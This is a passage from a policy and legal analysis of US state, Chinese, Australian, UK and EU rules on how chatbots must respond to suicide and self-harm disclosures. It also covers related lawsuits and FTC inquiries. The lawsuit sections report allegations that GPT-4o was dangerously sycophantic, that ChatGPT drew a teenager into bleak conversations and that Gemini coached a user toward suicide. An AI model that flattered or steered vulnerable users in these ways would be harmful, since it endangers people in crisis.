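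A high count could also come from a growing user base or from false alarms. None of the three laws requires operators to publish the number of users who made disclosures, or any estimate of how many disclosures the chatbot missed. Without those figures, readers can't tell from a rising count whether a chatbot is getting better or worse at helping people. It is also unclear whether a hotline number in the model's ordinary reply qualifies as a "notification", or only a separate banner does.

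### The other eight states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists eight more states with companion chatbot laws: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. All eight require a crisis protocol, so all twelve states with such laws do.

The count the lawyers published in September 2026 was probably still accurate in early December. The major chatbot laws that followed came from California and New York, which were already on the list. A Michigan bill had passed only one chamber, according to the November version of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which counted nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states that year.

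Other counts differ slightly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) also counted twelve states in June, but it named only eleven, and Hawaii's governor hadn't yet signed that state's bill. In October, Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) listed twelve companion laws in eleven states. The page, on an app maker's website, leaves out any law that Moen couldn't read in an official source, which may explain why it lists one fewer state.

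The protocols vary in what they cover. MultiState reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island extend them to threats of harm to others, and that Georgia, like Washington, includes eating disorders. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado and Georgia, like Oregon, require a way to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Hawaii's law and California's SB 243 both require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Tobey and colleagues count this as an indirect reference to clinical practice, but they say only Hawaii's and Oregon's laws contain any such reference.

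Some other states regulate chatbots and self-harm without requiring a protocol. Texas prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm, and New Hampshire makes it a form of child endangerment for a chatbot to do so, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*. These laws address harmful output, so an operator could obey them even if its chatbot never detected a disclosure. Tobey and colleagues report that at least eight states also have laws specifically about mental health chatbots, which restrict products from being presented as licensed professionals.

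### The same disclosure to two chatbots

Suppose that in February 2027, when all four laws in the table are in force, an adult tells a companion app that they have been thinking about suicide. The app remembers past conversations, sends messages asking how they are feeling, and talks with them about their family.

This app fits all four definitions. In New York, it must refer the user to a crisis service. California and Washington require a referral too, and the operator must have measures against harmful content. In Oregon, the app must give the contact details for 988 and a link to it, and must do more if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts.

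The same person then sends the same message to a general-purpose chatbot, which also remembers past conversations. Here the definitions leave real doubt.

| State | Why the law might apply | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| **New York** | The chatbot remembers the user and can discuss their personal life for months | It may never ask unprompted emotional questions, and its developer can argue that it is primarily a research and efficiency tool |
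| **California** | It can meet social needs, and people don't use it "only" for productivity | The developer can argue that answering questions fluently isn't the same as sustaining a relationship |
| **Washington** | The definition requires neither a companionship purpose nor an ability to meet social needs | A user who switches off memory may leave it unable to sustain a relationship |
| **Oregon** | It doesn't operate "solely" for work or study, so the exemption probably fails | The developer may not have designed it to simulate companionship |

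California's and Washington's laws probably apply to a chatbot like this, and New York's and Oregon's probably don't. Asking whether the user is safe shouldn't bring it under New York's law, because the question responds to what the user has just written and so isn't really unprompted. Following good crisis practice also shouldn't cause an assistant to be classified as a companion.

The user's position would be clearer in a state with a broader definition. According to Eichen, the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation. Tobey and colleagues also put Connecticut in this group. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to fit that description, but none of these five laws was in force in early December 2026.

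The person might not notice any difference in the first reply, because current chatbots nearly always recommend outside help anyway. The bigger difference is that an operator the law doesn't cover need not publish its protocol or count its referrals, and nobody can use that law against it if a later version of its chatbot stops referring people to help.

### What the laws leave open

None of the four laws sets an accuracy standard for detection. New York requires "reasonable efforts" and Washington "reasonable methods", while California and Oregon refer to evidence. None defines suicidal ideation either, so it is unclear whether a passive wish to be dead counts. New York and Washington define self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", so their laws clearly cover non-suicidal self-injury.

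Suppose 1,000 users of a companion app disclose suicidal thoughts in a year, 600 of them plainly and 400 only through hints. A simple keyword filter might catch all 600 plain disclosures and none of the hints. A better classifier might also catch 300 of the hints. An operator could still argue that the filter is a reasonable method, particularly for a small company, though that argument should get weaker as good classifiers become cheaper and more common. An "evidence-based" standard has a similar problem, even though it sounds stricter, because an operator can cite evidence for a method that works well on plain disclosures and poorly on hints.

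Washington's law also covers eating disorders, which makes detection even harder. Gluck asks how operators would distinguish harmful messages from ordinary ones about health. Someone who asks about cutting out sugar may be managing diabetes or may have an eating disorder that the chatbot can't detect.

The laws regulate the quality of the reply even less. An operator in New York could meet the explicit requirements with a chatbot that detects the disclosure, gives a hotline number and says nothing kind. Article 47 also requires the protocol to be for "addressing" suicidal ideation, which might require more, but the only response it specifies is the referral. None of the four laws requires empathy, a question about safety or a reply that makes sense to the user.

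The rules on content fill part of the gap. Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent descriptions of how to self-harm, so a chatbot that gave such instructions would raise an obvious problem even if it also gave a hotline number. Help with a farewell note could fall outside both Washington's and Oregon's rules, because the note might not encourage suicide or describe how to attempt it. California's phrase "suicide, or self-harm content" could cover the note, but it could also cover a sympathetic conversation about suicidal thoughts or a novel about grief, and the law doesn't say which of these count.

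### Published protocols and enforcement

California's law has led to at least one public protocol, Inflection AI's for Pi. Anthropic has also published a protocol for Claude, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the company accepts that Claude is a companion chatbot. The law requires "details on the protocol" but doesn't specify which, so an operator could probably comply without revealing how many disclosures its detector misses, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

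There has been little time for enforcement. By early December 2026, New York's law had been in force for about thirteen months and California's for eleven, and the other nine states apart from Hawaii couldn't yet enforce theirs. California won't have its first official figures until operators begin reporting in July 2027. Colorado may clarify its requirements sooner. Tobey and colleagues note that its attorney general released proposed rules in August 2026, which may shape how the state enforces its law. Developers also face pressure from federal agency inquiries and private lawsuits over deaths.

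### Stricter rules for minors

California and New York have since gone further for children. In September 2026, California enacted *Senate Bill No. 1119* (California Legislature, 2026), also called Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm and could face legal liability if they fail to act, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

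This turns something OpenAI chose to offer into a legal duty. OpenAI supported the law. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute had trouble getting the company's existing parental alerts to arrive. If those results reflect ordinary use, OpenAI may need to make its alerts much more sensitive in California, which would give parents more false alarms.

The law could also affect adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. An operator that doesn't want to check ages might therefore give adults who disclose suicidal thoughts the same restricted experience as a 14-year-old.

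New York's second law prohibits chatbot features that are unsafe for minors. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* places it in a new Article 48, next to the existing protocol requirement. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers 12 broad categories of features, including encouraging self-harm. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000, and Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the state will set up a website for complaints about chatbot companies. A ban on encouraging self-harm doesn't specify how a chatbot should respond when a teenager discloses it, so the referral requirement in Article 47 remains the main rule for disclosures.

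### Could federal law displace these rules?

Congress could override the state laws, but it hadn't done so by August 2026. That month, Gluck and Fryc's tracker listed three federal chatbot bills and no federal chatbot law. The House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, while the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act had each cleared a Senate committee. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

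The effect of a federal law would depend on how Congress handled pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress could set a national minimum and let states require more, which would add a protection for users in the 38 states without a companion chatbot law and leave existing protections in place. It could instead replace the state rules entirely. If the federal rule required only a hotline number, Oregon's "additional intervention" and Washington's referral counts would no longer be required.

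The president has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or free speech. It also threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous AI rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out that the order cannot pre-empt state laws as an act of Congress can, so they stand unless a court blocks them.

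A free-speech challenge would probably threaten some parts of these laws more than others. A state could fairly easily defend a requirement to display a crisis line, because the message is brief and factual. Limits on what a chatbot may write about suicide regulate content more directly, and California's broad wording may be the most vulnerable to challenge.

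## What do other countries require?

Of China, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, only China requires chatbots to respond in a particular way when a user reveals that they may be suicidal. Australia and the UK mainly regulate harmful content, especially where children might see it. The EU requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, but neither its AI Act nor its Digital Services Act specifies how they must respond to a suicidal user.

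### China

China published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 and final rules on 10 April 2026. The final rules, which took effect on 15 July, drop the draft's most demanding requirement, that a person take over the conversation, but keep the duty to contact someone the user knows.

The draft rules in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have required providers to prepare template replies for users at high risk that comforted them, encouraged them to seek help and told them how to get professional assistance. If a user explicitly talked about carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human would have had to take over the conversation, and the provider would have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

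The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the takeover "a striking and logistically complicated requirement". A rough calculation supports that. If a service had 100 million weekly users and OpenAI's rate of 0.15% applied, 150,000 people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Talking to each of them for half an hour would take about 1,900 full-time staff, before counting false alarms. The draft's trigger was narrower than OpenAI's measure, so the real number would be lower, but probably still large. Staffing is a plausible reason for the change, although many suicide prevention specialists want a warm handoff to a trained person.

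City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation of the final text, shows what replaced it. Article 13 covers two situations:

- **Extreme emotional swings.** The provider must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help.
- **A clear threat to life or health, such as suicide or self-harm.** The provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

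The first of these Chinese requirements is to comfort the user, which the American state laws do not require. Those laws require a crisis referral, whereas China's final text no longer mentions giving the user a route to professional help at this stage. A companion chatbot could apparently comply by soothing the user and suggesting that they talk to someone, without naming a hotline.

The final rules apply the duty to contact someone to more users than the draft did. The draft required guardian or emergency contact details only from minors and older users, but Article 12 of the final rules requires providers to collect them from users generally. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, by comparison, works only for adults who choose to set it up. Article 13 requires providers to protect users' privacy, but it doesn't specify how much they may tell the contact. It also makes no exception for a teenager whose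 guardian is part of the problem.

Other articles of the Chinese rules limit how far the chatbot itself can go in supporting a user. Providers may not pander to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent, and must end the session promptly when a user asks to leave. If someone discloses suicidal thoughts and then asks to stop, the chatbot can't keep them talking, though the provider presumably must still contact someone. Just Security describes the rules as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment directly, and argues that American lawmakers should treat emotional dependency as a risk for all ages.

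The rules apply to providers that offer the public in China a service that imitates a person's character, thinking and communication style and involves continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. However, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists customer service among the fields the rules cover. The two accounts are compatible if coverage depends on how a service behaves rather than what its provider calls it.

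There is therefore a good argument that a general-purpose assistant such as DeepSeek's is exempt, but the argument is weaker if the assistant also maintains an emotional relationship with its users. The rules probably don't cover foreign companies. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the text doesn't mention foreign providers and says it is unlikely to apply to those based abroad.

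Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must cover how they identify and handle users in extreme situations, so regulators will see more of these procedures than most American states require companies to publish. The maximum fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000). An order to stop offering the service would be a much greater threat to a large company.

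### Australia

Australia's rules are meant to keep self-harm material away from children. Industry bodies drafted them, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, registered them as enforceable codes. They have applied to companion chatbots since 9 March 2026, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

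eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), a factsheet, says that the codes focus on pornography, very violent material, and material on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. Adults keep their access to material that is legal for them.

eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) sets out the details for standalone chatbots. It covers any service that lets users generate material with machine learning and could produce the restricted kinds. This definition can include general-purpose assistants as well as companion chatbots, but it excludes services whose controls make the risk of restricted material "immaterial".

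The provider of a covered service then assesses how likely Australian children are to generate self-harm material with it, and its main duties depend on the result:

| Risk | What the provider must do about self-harm material |
|---|---|
| **High** | Check users' ages, where feasible, and keep children from the service or the material |
| **Moderate** | Either do the same, or prevent the material, test the model regularly and fix problems |
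| **Low** | Neither |

A developer can reduce its obligations by making its model refuse reliably. That should prevent some serious harm, but it gives the developer no reason to improve the rest of the reply.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in a March statement (eSafety, 2026) that the codes also require companion chatbots to "provide appropriate crisis and mental health information and services". The closest measure in the code for standalone chatbots requires high-risk services to have a place for safety information, including how to contact outside counselling and support services. This is much weaker than a crisis referral, because the chatbot doesn't have to mention the information in a conversation. The provider has to publish it whether or not anyone discloses anything. None of the measures on what these chatbots generate requires a particular reply to a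 disclosure.

Companion features inside social networks fall under a separate code, eSafety's *Social Media Services (Core Features) Online Safety Code* (2026), which likewise bases their obligations on the risk of restricted material. The shared definitions in eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) describe these features as simulating friendships or intimate relationships, and distinguish them from productivity assistants.

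The duties mostly fall on the operator. A company that supplies a model for other businesses to build into their products counts as an enterprise service, which the code automatically treats as low-risk. Under the code, an operator that doesn't control the model well enough to use every safeguard should rely on whatever other systems it has.

eSafety reported in March that the companion services Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators. The code requires high- and moderate-risk services to have, or have access to, enough qualified people to oversee safety, so a company with nobody in that role would have to hire staff or arrange outside help. It would be even further from meeting a duty like China's to intervene in individual crises. eSafety has made chatbots one of its first priorities under the codes, but it is looking for systemic failures and doesn't plan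 to pursue individual incidents.

### The United Kingdom

The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires providers to manage the risks from illegal content and content harmful to children. Fenwick (2026) explains that Parliament wanted to address harms on services such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, particularly harms to children. Ofcom, the regulator, had linked a number of deaths to online material that encouraged suicide or self-harm or gave detailed information about it. Its 2024 research suggested that 4% of UK internet users had seen content promoting suicide in the previous month.

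A private conversation with a chatbot isn't much like a social network. The Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and "user-to-user" services. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* notes that the last category is broad and covers content that users generate, upload or share. But the Act deals with content that *other* users can encounter.

A platform where people publish chatbot characters for others to talk to is therefore probably a user-to-user service, and a chatbot that searches the web may be a search service. A chatbot that has no user-published characters, does not search the web and keeps conversations private probably fell outside the Act as Parliament passed it in 2023. Extending the Act's content duties to every chatbot would close this gap for illegal material, but would not by itself require any particular response to a disclosure.

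For services within its scope, the Act has different rules for different kinds of suicide and self-harm content:

- Encouraging or assisting suicide is a priority offence, which means that services must take proactive steps against such content. Encouraging serious self-harm joined the list in 2026.
- Services that children are likely to use must protect them from legal content that promotes suicide or self-harm.
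- The largest services must give adults tools that make them less likely to encounter legal suicide and self-harm content, or that warn them about it, as LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) explains.

Computer Weekly quotes Ofcom as saying that its updates after the 2026 change should improve how services identify, assess and reduce these risks. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend specific measures. The UK government says that providers count as complying if they follow every relevant measure, and that they may choose other measures if they can show that these work equally well.

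Ofcom's code for search services recommends that the largest general search engines show crisis prevention information, including a helpline, when someone searches for information about suicide. This resembles a crisis referral, but it covers search requests rather than conversations, and it's unclear how it would apply to an AI assistant that sometimes searches the web. The UK therefore has a model for a duty to respond, but hasn't clearly applied it to chatbots.

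### The European Union

The AI Act's most direct rule for chatbots is Article 50, which since 2 August 2026 has required them to make clear that they are AI systems, unless this is already obvious. This matches one of the broadly accepted elements of a good response to a suicide or self-harm disclosure, but the rule applies to every conversation.

The Act also bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. A companion chatbot that pressured a vulnerable user towards self-harm could well breach this ban. A chatbot that ignored a disclosure or gave the wrong hotline probably wouldn't, because a poor reply isn't usually manipulation.

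The EU's Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries, including platforms and search engines. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. A company in this group could improve its crisis replies to reduce this risk, but the law does not require that particular measure. As in the UK, a private chatbot that doesn't host other people's posts or search the web fits poorly into the law's main categories.

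Neither law requires a chatbot to detect a disclosure, refer the user to a crisis service, ask about their safety or continue the conversation.

### Content rules and duties to respond

| | China | Australia | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main aim** | Preventing emotional dependency and intervening in crises | Keeping restricted material from children | Reducing illegal content and protecting children | Transparency, and preventing manipulation and systemic risks |
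| **General-purpose chatbots** | Exempt without continuing emotional interaction | Covered if they could produce restricted material | Depends on sharing or search features | Covered by the transparency rule |
| **Self-harm content** | No encouraging, glorifying or hinting at it | Age checks or prevention, depending on risk | Duties vary with legality and the user's age | No specific rule for chatbots |
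| **Reply to a disclosure** | Calm the user, encourage help-seeking, intervene if life is at risk | Not prescribed | Not prescribed for chatbots | Not prescribed |
| **Contacting another person** | Required in life-threatening cases | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A content rule is easier to enforce than China's duty because a regulator can examine a reply without knowing much about the user. To enforce China's duty, the regulator also has to decide whether the user was in an extreme state and whether the provider noticed in time. But a content rule only restricts what a chatbot produces, so it does little to help someone who wrote that they wanted to die but never asked for anything dangerous.

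### Where one behaviour can't satisfy two regimes

A company can manage many of these differences by adopting the stricter rule everywhere. China, for example, bans virtual partners for minors. A provider that excluded minors from such a service worldwide would comply with this ban without breaking any Australian rule.

A filter that deletes the chatbot's whole reply whenever a conversation turns to suicide would be an effective way to avoid producing harmful content in Australia, but in China it would breach the duty to calm the user and encourage them to seek help. The blocked replies in the DistressBench study suggest that this could easily happen.

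Chinese and EU rules probably conflict most clearly over contacting a relative. China requires it when a user's life is clearly at risk, whether or not the user agrees at the time. EU data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive, and its exception for protecting someone's life applies only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. A company could ask for consent at sign-up, but consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if people can't use the chatbot without it. The same product would therefore probably need a compulsory emergency contact in China and an optional one in the EU.

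Age checks could also produce opposite results in Australia and China. If a high-risk companion service in Australia discovers during a conversation that a user is 15, it must block their access to either the service or the restricted material. Blocking only the material and letting the conversation continue would be much better for the teenager, but closing the account would also satisfy the Australian code, even if the teenager had just disclosed suicidal thoughts. In China, the provider would have to respond to the teenager's distress and, if their life were clearly at risk, contact a guardian.

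## What do lawsuits and federal agencies demand of developers?

American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have led to settlements and early rulings, but apparently no court has decided yet how a chatbot must respond to a disclosure. Federal agencies have asked developers for information without setting a minimum response. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) points out that judges could set de facto standards through their rulings before Congress passes any.

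### How a court could create a minimum

Most of the plaintiffs rely on some combination of three claims:

- **Negligence.** The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm.
- **Product liability.** The plaintiff must show that a product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.
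- **Failure to warn.** The plaintiff must show that the company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about, and that a warning would have prevented the harm.

These duties are general, and courts make them specific by applying them to the facts of a case. Suppose a jury finds a company negligent because its classifier flagged a user's messages for weeks while the chatbot never mentioned outside help. The verdict would bind only that company, but other developers would learn that the same omission could cost them money. If an appeals court upheld the reasoning, lower courts in that state would generally have to follow it.

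Courts also treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, though it isn't conclusive. Nearly all current chatbots refer users to help after a plain disclosure, so a company whose chatbot didn't would struggle to defend the omission. A practice that no rule requires could become a legal duty in this way. It's much harder to predict what a jury would expect after a user refuses help, because chatbots respond to refusals so differently.

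Causation is often the hardest part to prove. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, notes that many factors influence a suicide, so courts must examine causation case by case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, a mother in Florida filed what her lawyers describe as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. Her teenage son had died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired some of its key engineers.

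Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives users a right to receive what its chatbots write, and that its app is a service, not a product. Google said it had no role in the death.

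In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what the chatbot did or whether it caused the death.

| Question | Conway's answer | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| **Is chatbot output protected speech?** | She was "not prepared to hold" that it was at this stage | Whether fuller arguments would change her mind |
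| **Is the app a product?** | Yes, for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about its ideas or expression | Where design ends and expression begins |
| **Did the company owe a duty of care?** | Yes, on the facts alleged, because it released an app with a foreseeable risk that it could control | What reasonable care required |
| **Could the failure-to-warn claim proceed?** | Yes, because the mother alleged that a warning would have led her to keep her son off the app | Whether it really would have |
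| **Could Google be liable?** | Yes, on the facts alleged, as a supplier of a component and for aiding the company | What Google knew and contributed |

Whether the app counts as a product matters for disclosures because a chatbot's reply is largely expression. The mother complained about the characters' remarks on suicide, but also about their human mannerisms and the lack of age checks and reporting tools. Under Conway's reasoning, product liability might require a company to add a classifier or a crisis banner, but might not cover a reply that was merely cold or unhelpful. A negligence claim might cover such a reply, since negligence doesn't depend on whether the app is a product.

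The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this line between design and expression isn't real. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves expression. He also worries about the ruling on Google. If developers can be strictly liable for supplying a model for someone else's app, they might stop doing so. That would probably reduce the number of poorly protected apps, but it would also leave users with fewer chatbots and the largest developers with less competition.

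Conway's hesitation over whether chatbot output is speech has drawn more criticism. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory and notes that courts have used the First Amendment for decades to bar similar claims against other media. To justify treating chatbots differently, Conway cited a Supreme Court justice's suggestion that when a company leaves a decision to a language model, perhaps no person has made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects. Goldman replies that words strung together are plainly speech and that the real question is who is speaking.

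AEI's commentator believes the First Amendment covers chatbot output, and expects that this protection would defeat most claims, including negligence, unless a plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. If courts accepted this view, they would have little power to set a minimum standard for what a chatbot writes.

No higher court ruled on the matter in Garcia. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle multiple suits by families, and Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. The settlement may have taken longer to finalize, since Tech Justice Law, which represents the mother, still listed the case as active on 18 February.

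A settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused a death or whether the company would have won. It sets no precedent, and any agreed safety changes bind only the parties. Conway's ruling can still influence other judges, but they don't have to follow it.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the platform if no buyer made a workable offer to keep it running. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. Lawsuits can therefore help push a company out of the market without any court explaining what its chatbot should have done.

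### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

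OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 response, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's view that a full reading of his chat history supports its position.

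Accounts of the case sometimes present one side's version as fact. For example, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* states that ChatGPT didn't encourage Raine to seek professional help, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count. The full transcripts could show how many of the messages it counted recommended a professional, but no court appears to have made a finding on this.

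The case could test how far crisis referrals protect a developer from liability. If OpenAI's count of referrals is right, ChatGPT repeatedly did what most proposed minimum standards would require. A court could still hold the company liable if other replies in the same conversations did harm, and developers would then have to do much more than provide a hotline number. If the court accepted repeated referrals as a complete defence, companies would have a strong incentive to add a hotline number to every reply and less reason to improve the rest of it.

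### The later suits

By the end of 2025, plaintiffs in at least ten known suits had accused OpenAI or Character Technologies of harming users. Frances and Pierre (2026) count six adults and four minors among those users, seven of whom had died by suicide. Plaintiffs filed seven of the suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Their main allegation, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

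The plaintiffs mostly attack ChatGPT's design, an approach that worked in Garcia. In their joint petition, they object to the chatbot's memory for intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, tendency to affirm users' emotions and constant availability. OpenAI can't simply remove all of these, because clinicians want a chatbot to show empathy and continue the conversation. If the plaintiffs won on the broadest version of this argument, developers might have to make their chatbots colder to people in distress.

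In February 2026, the Superior Court of California put twelve cases, including Raine, under common management (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported this, and the Raine family opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. The court found the cases complex and suitable for coordination but did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

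At a hearing on 24 July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Coordinating the California cases should at least reduce the risk of contradictory rulings among them.

Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October. In one, the family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into bleak philosophical conversations over several months. If this is true, a duty to respond to disclosures might have taken effect too late to help, because the harm would have begun before he had anything to disclose. The other two plaintiffs survived and say that ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

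OpenAI also faces a federal case, Lyons v. OpenAI, over whether ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. A related state case concerns her death. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the Lyons case in favour of the state proceedings, citing "substantial doubt" that they would resolve all the issues. The decision leaves liability undecided and means that a state court and a federal court could judge the same conversations differently.

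The first wrongful death suit against Google over Gemini followed in March 2026. O'Brien (2026) reports that the father of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, blames the chatbot for a series of delusions that ended in his son's suicide. His claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Google's defence resembles OpenAI's. In Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, a spokesperson said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

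According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026), Google had not filed a formal answer as of April, and the court had scheduled the first case management conference for June. The case may show whether a company must do more when a chatbot recognises a crisis but the user is no longer in touch with reality. A hotline number seems unlikely to be enough for someone who doesn't believe they are ill.

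States have also begun to sue. Kentucky accused Character Technologies of unfair and deceptive practices in early 2026, and Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to a video linked from CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). A state suing over deceptive practices may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

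### Did the lawsuits produce the safeguards?

On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a post about blocking harmful content better and making emergency services easier to reach. It then introduced parental controls in September 2025, a model update developed with clinicians in October, and the Trusted Contact safeguard in May 2026. Character.AI announced in October 2025, a year after the Garcia suit, that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

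The lawsuits probably had some influence, but the order of events doesn't prove it, because OpenAI faced other pressure at the same time. Eight days before the Raine suit, the journalist Laura Reiley published an essay about her daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT before her death. NPR reports that Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. California legislators were also working on their companion chatbot law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in September. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* links OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing to that inquiry, not to the lawsuits.

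OpenAI had already introduced safe completions with GPT-5 before the Raines sued. Anthropic isn't a defendant in any of the cases above, yet it built a classifier and a crisis banner for Claude. It may have wanted to avoid being sued, but it could equally have acted for clinical or ethical reasons.

Internal documents would be better evidence than dates, and plaintiffs may obtain some through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant material. A new safeguard isn't an admission of fault, and federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

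### The FTC and state attorneys general

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders didn't require the companies to change how their chatbots respond to suicide and self-harm disclosures.

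The FTC went further in 2026 and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These categories could easily include self-harm, but they could also refer mainly to security failures, so the subpoenas aren't clear evidence that the FTC is investigating crisis responses.

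If the FTC did bring a case over suicide or self-harm disclosures, deception would be one obvious basis. A company that advertises alerts to parents and then fails to send them may have misled its customers. Such cases would hold each company to its own promises, not to a shared baseline. Deception would be harder to argue against a company that promised very little, although the FTC could still argue that a dangerous product was unfair.

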